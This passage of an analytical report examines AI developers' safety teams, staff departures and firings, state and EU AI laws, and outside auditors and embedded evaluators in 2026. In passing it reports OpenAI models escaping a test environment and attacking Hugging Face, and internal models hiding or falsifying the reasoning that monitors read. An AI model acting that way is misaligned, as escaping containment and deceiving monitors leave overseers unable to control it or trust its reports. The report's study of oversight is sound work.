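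He said he left because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own, but they had become too much for him. OpenAI had offered to support his independent work. He also warned that treating AI as a zero-sum race between democracies and autocracies makes companies more likely to cut corners on safety, but he did not give this policy view as his reason for leaving.

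OpenAI then closed the AGI Readiness team. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the others went to various teams. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage had not specified how OpenAI was redeploying them, but he arranged to pass some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was setting up.

That arrangement lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in February 2026 OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The team's job had been to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so OpenAI probably lost less technical research by closing it than by ending Superalignment. But a project that began in AGI Readiness could have been on its third team in under a year and a half, and some knowledge tends to get lost each time a project changes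 teams.

Changes like these don't always mean that a company has dropped the work. Obsolete reported that in 2025 the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, stepped down and announced that he had become an "intern" and gone back to building things. OpenAI said it had consolidated its safety governance, not abandoned it.

### The case for putting safety inside research

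OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations in 2026. In July, Heidecke, who had defended the company's faster testing a year earlier, told colleagues he was leaving. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Heidecke gave no public reason, and Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety work to launch products faster.

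Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that integration would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Suppose a model's training setup accidentally rewards cheating on coding problems. A safety researcher on the training team might fix the setup in an afternoon, before the run starts. A separate team that sees only the finished model would have to ask for more training, which could take weeks and delay a launch. Managers are much more likely to agree to the early fix than to more training.

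Critics quoted no such example, but they argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The shuttle's safety staff had the same weakness. OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat better, because a different executive, Greg Brockman, runs its product teams. But Glaese is now responsible both for improving models and for the people who judge whether they are safe.

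Chen's memo to staff also linked the change to the pace of development. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He did not blame rivals, but the company was reorganizing its safety staff to keep up with its release schedule when it could have slowed the schedule.

OpenAI could show that integration works by publishing a comparison of safety work before and after the merger. If Chen is right, safety staff should find more problems before training ends and fewer just before launch. Their objections should change models more often, and their share of staff and computing power should not fall. It would also help to know whether Jain can appeal to the board when Glaese disagrees with her.

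The early evidence is mixed. In the week of the reorganization, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it had found more worrying misaligned behavior in that model than in earlier ones. Less than three months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the merged organization could still stop a launch. But the merger was meant to catch faults earlier, and OpenAI found GPT-6.1's faults late enough to disrupt a planned launch. Three months may be too soon to expect earlier detection.

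xAI offers another, weaker comparison. Ba, one of its founders, led both research and safety there, and the company still got one of the lowest grades in the December 2025 AI Safety Index. Combining the two jobs clearly doesn't guarantee good safety work.

### Departures from xAI and Anthropic

Ba left xAI in February 2026 and thanked Elon Musk in a friendly post. Nolan (2026) wrote in *X-odus* that the reasons for the recent exits were unclear. There were reports of tension inside xAI over the pace of product development, and Musk had just merged the company with SpaceX. It's unclear whether either influenced Ba, so his departure shouldn't count as evidence about competition.

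Sharma resigned from Anthropic the same month. He had led its Safeguards Research Team, where he worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that employees repeatedly face pressure to set aside their core values. That could describe commercial pressure, but he did not say so. Gizmodo noted that he thought the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI. Later that month, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but his letter doesn't support a link between the two events.

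Coxon announced on September 8 that he was quitting Anthropic, in a post that over 100 million people saw within a day. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He had worked at both. In passages that CTech quoted, he said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how high the stakes were. He said people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

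Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it to happen, though, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead.

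In his resignation letter, the most famous of the year, he therefore predicts erosion more than he reports it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* made a similar point about Coxon, who thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under but did not call it fake. That is closer to Gan's model, in which safety work keeps its budget and still falls behind, than to a team losing its computing power.

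### How much a resignation proves

People who resign and explain why in public tend to be unhappier than colleagues who stay, and readers never hear from most of those who leave quietly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that a 2024 open letter by AI company insiders would be a "Rorschach test", in which readers would see whatever they already believed about AI safety.

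Money can distort what former employees say in either direction. OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize it if they wanted to keep their vested shares, until Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, exposed the practice in May 2024. Silence from people who left before then is therefore very weak evidence that they had no concerns. Criticism may also have grown afterward partly because people felt freer to speak, even if conditions inside the company had not changed.

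Skeptics complain that people raise moral objections only after they get rich. Some demanded that anyone who resigns on principle disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. The complaint fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company too.

Resignations are also not independent of one another. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI after Brundage did, cited a change in the company's culture since key colleagues had gone, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. If one respected leader's exit persuades five others to leave, the six departures are not six separate judgments about the company.

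The best available count of OpenAI's safety staff before and after the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024. Given OpenAI's growth, their share of its staff would have fallen from about 4% to about 1%. But Kokotajlo was a critic who had himself left in April. Some former members of Superalignment continued similar work on other teams, and OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models.

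High turnover elsewhere makes the loss of safety staff less remarkable but doesn't fully account for it. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had written with colleagues in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still there in October 2024, which implies that about 30% to 35% left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose six to eight people in eight months, while Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of 14. The comparison is rough because several of the 29 left together to start Anthropic. At xAI, five of the 11 founders who remained in early 2025 left within a year, a similar proportion to the one in Kokotajlo's figures but over a longer period.

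Safety researchers who leave one developer often continue the work somewhere else. Collin Burns, whom the US government briefly chose to run its testing center, was among the OpenAI staff who left in 2024, and he then worked at Anthropic. Tomek Korbak joined OpenAI from Anthropic, Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research, a safety organization he had helped found, and Jasmine Wang from Britain's AI institute. The field may lose little from these moves, but the company that researchers leave may lose more, because outsiders usually can't examine its unreleased models.

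Hiring and transfers matter as much as exits. Anthropic moved more than 100 people into safety and security work in November 2026, far more than had resigned in protest that year. But people new to safety may take months to learn the job, and some of those transferred went to security, which doesn't replace alignment research.

### Warnings that OpenAI set aside

Objections written before an accident are better evidence than resignation letters, because the writers could not have known the outcome. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environment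 and attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and that it acts promptly on reported problems, but this record shows that its safety function could not change the decision. The executives' reason was a release date, which is what we would expect if competitive pressure erodes safety work. The report doesn't establish whether the date was set out of fear of a particular rival.

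The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety staff had more influence by late September. The attack on Hugging Face probably helped, since executives find it harder to dismiss a warning when a similar warning has just come true. If so, the safety staff's influence may weaken again as memories of the attack fade.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said the company fired her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. They denied leaking to the press.

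OpenAI disputed their account. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in dealings with the outside evaluators. It also said it does not fire people for raising concerns. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, wrote that the type of information mattered a great deal and that the company had not disclosed enough. Without the details, outsiders can't tell who is right.

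The firings could discourage safety staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak because they no longer knew what was allowed. The three asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, which would help whether or not they had done anything wrong. They also wrote that until that week employees could raise concerns and disagree openly. Coming from people with a grievance, this praise counts against the idea that OpenAI had been silencing its safety staff since 2024.

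Competition may have contributed indirectly, as it did when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. A safety researcher who talks frankly to an outside evaluator does useful work but also creates a commercial risk.

Robinson resigned in the same week. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

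Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduced a passage in which he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which get larger as models become more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He did not think new rules alone would achieve this. Because he led the writing of OpenAI's rules, this is strong testimony for decoupling, although it is still one man's judgment.

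### Employees who stayed

Statements from staff who agree with the critics but keep their jobs are less affected by the selection problem, and these staff risk more by speaking than those who have left. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

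Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. He also wrote that many employees "desperately want to slow down". Neither he nor Hubinger said that Anthropic had cut or overruled a safety team. They were describing a company whose safety work might not be enough even if it was sincere and well funded.

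More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies raised similar concerns in July 2026, when they signed a petition calling for ways to slow automated AI development deliberately, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Korbak and his colleagues counted 394 signers at OpenAI, which would be just under a quarter of the 1,700 people who worked there in October 2024 and presumably a smaller share of its staff by 2026. That is a large number for a public petition about one's own employer, but people who declined to sign may have disagreed or only been cautious.

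In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies consider their strongest internal models unsafe to release. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources in November. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with the risks. Others thought the technical problems were fixable.

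Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. A monitoring team could then catch less even if it kept all its staff and computing power. Competition contributes to this only if it pushes developers to use such models before they have a better way to monitor them.

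In response to Mills, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly, and cited a training delay it had already decided on. Amodei announced the full set of pauses six days later. The employees' fear that executives would put profits first was therefore partly wrong in the short run, unless pressure from those employees helped cause the pauses.

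Mills's reporting resembles an interview study, but the sources were anonymous, she did not choose them at random, and some may not have worked at either company. Formal surveys have covered other groups and other questions. The AI Impacts survey of 2022, which Nolan cited, polled machine learning researchers in general, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. That figure does not show whether a safety team can delay a launch. A more useful survey would cover every safety employee at several developers, guarantee anonymity, and record how often they had objected to a release in the past year and what happened next.

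## Whether legal duties and outside inspectors hold up better

A company can't repeal a law the way it can overrule its safety staff or rewrite its own safety policy. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of developers' safety frameworks into legal duties, and in 2026 some developers let outside evaluators into their offices. Most of these arrangements still leave the important choices to the developers.

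### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

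The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

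New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version copies most of California's law but is stricter in a few ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new state office can write further rules.

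The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Williams and Freund note that the safety chapter of a code of practice makes the Act's broad duties concrete. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that refuse must show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, though the European Commission could not impose them on these developers until August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than California's $1 million.

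### A duty to keep your own promises

California mostly lets each company decide what goes in its framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Suppose one company promises four weeks of testing before each release and another promises "appropriate testing". If both test for three days, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. The law makes a precise promise more valuable to the public, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

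A company can also lawfully weaken its framework. It has 30 days to publish a major change and a justification, so it could change a rule on June 1, release a model on June 10 and explain the change on July 1. Using a competitor clause is also lawful, because the company is still following its framework. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so some promises in its better-known policy may not be legally binding.

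SB 53 does resist competitive pressure in one respect. It lets a developer ignore the risk from information only if people could also find that information somewhere other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't claim that help with a weapon is no longer a catastrophic risk because a rival's model offers the same help.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. Fortune reported that the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's framework required for a model with High capability in cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and said it had complied with the law. This was an allegation, not a finding, and only the attorney general can take such a case to court. The dispute shows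 how a company might defend itself by relying on unclear wording in its own framework.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under the California Legislature's definition, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. An incident can also count if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not during a test designed to provoke that behavior. A developer might therefore not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

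The computing threshold leaves another gap. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are exempt from the release reports, and as training methods improve, companies can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### How the laws got weaker

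Both states removed provisions that would have made erosion harder.

| Provision | California, earlier bill | California, final law | New York, as first signed | New York, final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Safety employees only | Employees and contractors | No special section |

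New York also dropped a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the provision most directly aimed at release decisions. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and most of the amendments brought it into line with California's. The two states mostly converged on the weaker version, though having one set of rules is a reasonable goal because it saves companies from doing similar paperwork twice.

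The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. The opponents were mostly business and technology groups, while Anthropic supported the bill. The record shows that industry opposition weakened the law, but not how much of that opposition came from competitive pressure, because companies without rivals also dislike fines and audits.

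The federal threat is more clearly linked to the race with China, which the White House had cited as its reason for removing AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that both state laws could conflict with an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". A later White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal, and both state laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

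Europe has also retreated from some of its AI rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, as part of a package meant to make European companies more competitive. The proposal left the main duties for the most capable models in place.

### Auditors by December 31

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on promises. Leading AI companies signed it with Trump on September 29, 2026, and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ABC News reported that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

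On December 3 the White House set a December 31 deadline for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies had agreed to both steps, but minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has agreed on what they should check.

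The first promise may change little at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have had safety teams for years. A company could meet the deadline by renaming an existing team. The Accord would do more to prevent erosion if it protected safety teams' budgets or gave them a right to object to a release.

The auditors could matter more, depending on who chooses them. If each company hires its own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the next contract. Car inspectors who compete for customers face the same problem. A four-week deadline also favors firms that the companies already know. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a government body assign the auditors, which would keep a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked. The US testing center is the obvious choice, but it would need far more than its current $10 million a year to supervise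 audits of six companies this large.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic started before the Accord, appointing the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to employees, but that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

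Accenture is an awkward choice to evaluate Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic admitted that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, which gives it some protection. But as both a contractor and a major customer, it has more reason than most evaluators to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

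The evaluation group METR is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people involved had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. METR took no payment for its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, only free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

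Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. That improves on METR's first review of the August Risk Report, which Anthropic could have blocked. But Anthropic can still make METR remove sensitive information from what it publishes.

METR used its freedom to criticize in May, when it wrote that one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected that the report used a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to be much evidence about the overall risk. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later.

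METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the November assessment for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, Bot Mutiny reported. The staff saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to Brinsa. Such limited access suited a study of research speed, which depends mostly on records, but it would be a poor way to check whether a model hides its intentions.

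Anthropic also withheld more evidence when the subject was closer to its business. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from a few marked cases, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment much more heavily. But the two assessments covered different questions, so the company may not have become more secretive in general.

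Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers can trust an evaluator with a spotless record for a while, even when they can't fully check its work. Adding a second evaluator with the same private access would be safer, because METR could be wrong without anyone outside knowing.

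None of these published results is known to have stopped a release. But outside inspection did lead OpenAI to expand its internal monitoring, after METR and Redwood Research found gaps in it. A change like this is better evidence of an inspector's influence than access alone, even though OpenAI could have ignored the findings.

### Protecting the people and the money

Disclosure laws and inspectors can reveal that a company is shrinking its safety team, but they don't stop it from doing so. A minimum for safety staff or spending would stop it, and Williams and Freund thought that adopting one would be a relatively small burden for Anthropic. A government could require one of every large developer, so that none would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying.

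OpenAI reportedly didn't give its Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged, which shows why a promise alone may not be enough. Enforcing a legal minimum for safety computing would require an inspector with access to the company's computing records, and embedded evaluators could have that access.

Companies could also meet a minimum without doing more safety work. A developer with 2,000 employees and a 5% minimum would need 100 people in safety. If it had only 60, it could relabel 40 people who filter spam or answer customers' complaints as safety staff. A narrow definition of safety work would prevent this but might exclude useful new kinds of research. A minimum also wouldn't slow the race by itself, since the companies in Gan's model responded to a larger safety share by going faster.

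The objection about China is strong against a spending minimum, because Chinese developers would not have to follow it. But if a company had to move a tenth of the computing power it uses for capability research to safety, and progress were proportional to computing power, it would lose only about five weeks of progress a year. That could be serious for a country with a lead of a few weeks, but not for one with a lead of a year. The loss would be smaller if the safety work made models more reliable, and so more useful.

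Whistleblower protection barely slows AI development. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports each quarter.

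But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It leaves out pretraining researchers like Jacob Coxon, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect them. It also doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak linked his disputed firing from OpenAI to his contacts with METR. A law that protected frank answers to accredited evaluators, while still punishing leaks of trade secrets, would make such disputes less common.

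Government inspectors need protection too. According to Cooley, New York will charge large developers a fee to fund its new oversight office. This would shield the office from some of the budget fights that have troubled the federal testing center. An agency funded by industry fees may grow too close to the industry, but the risk is smaller than with auditors that companies hire, because a developer can't take its fee to a more lenient regulator. Lawmakers could still cut the office's powers or leave its posts unfilled.

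Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed of AI development. Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, partly overlap with this list. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, which would settle who appoints them, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

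Vance's worry that safety rules protect incumbents applies less to these measures than to rules that cover every company, because the state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Embedded evaluators also depend every day on the cooperation of the people they judge. Rotating evaluators and barring them from taking a job with the company for a year or two afterward would help, but it would also make these scarce experts harder to recruit.

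### What anyone can judge so far

Outside evaluation has the most evidence behind it. METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic and kept its access, and an outside test at OpenAI led to better monitoring. But both companies volunteered, in a year when they wanted to reassure the public. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator objects to a release that a company badly wants to make.

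SB 53 has made companies publish documents in its eleven months in force, but that is too little time to show whether the fear of a lawsuit makes them keep their commitments. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 1, 2027, the same day New York's law takes effect. The European Commission's power to fine frontier developers is only a few months old. The Accord's auditors have not had time to report anything, and no government has tried requiring a minimum level of safety staff or computing power at a frontier developer.
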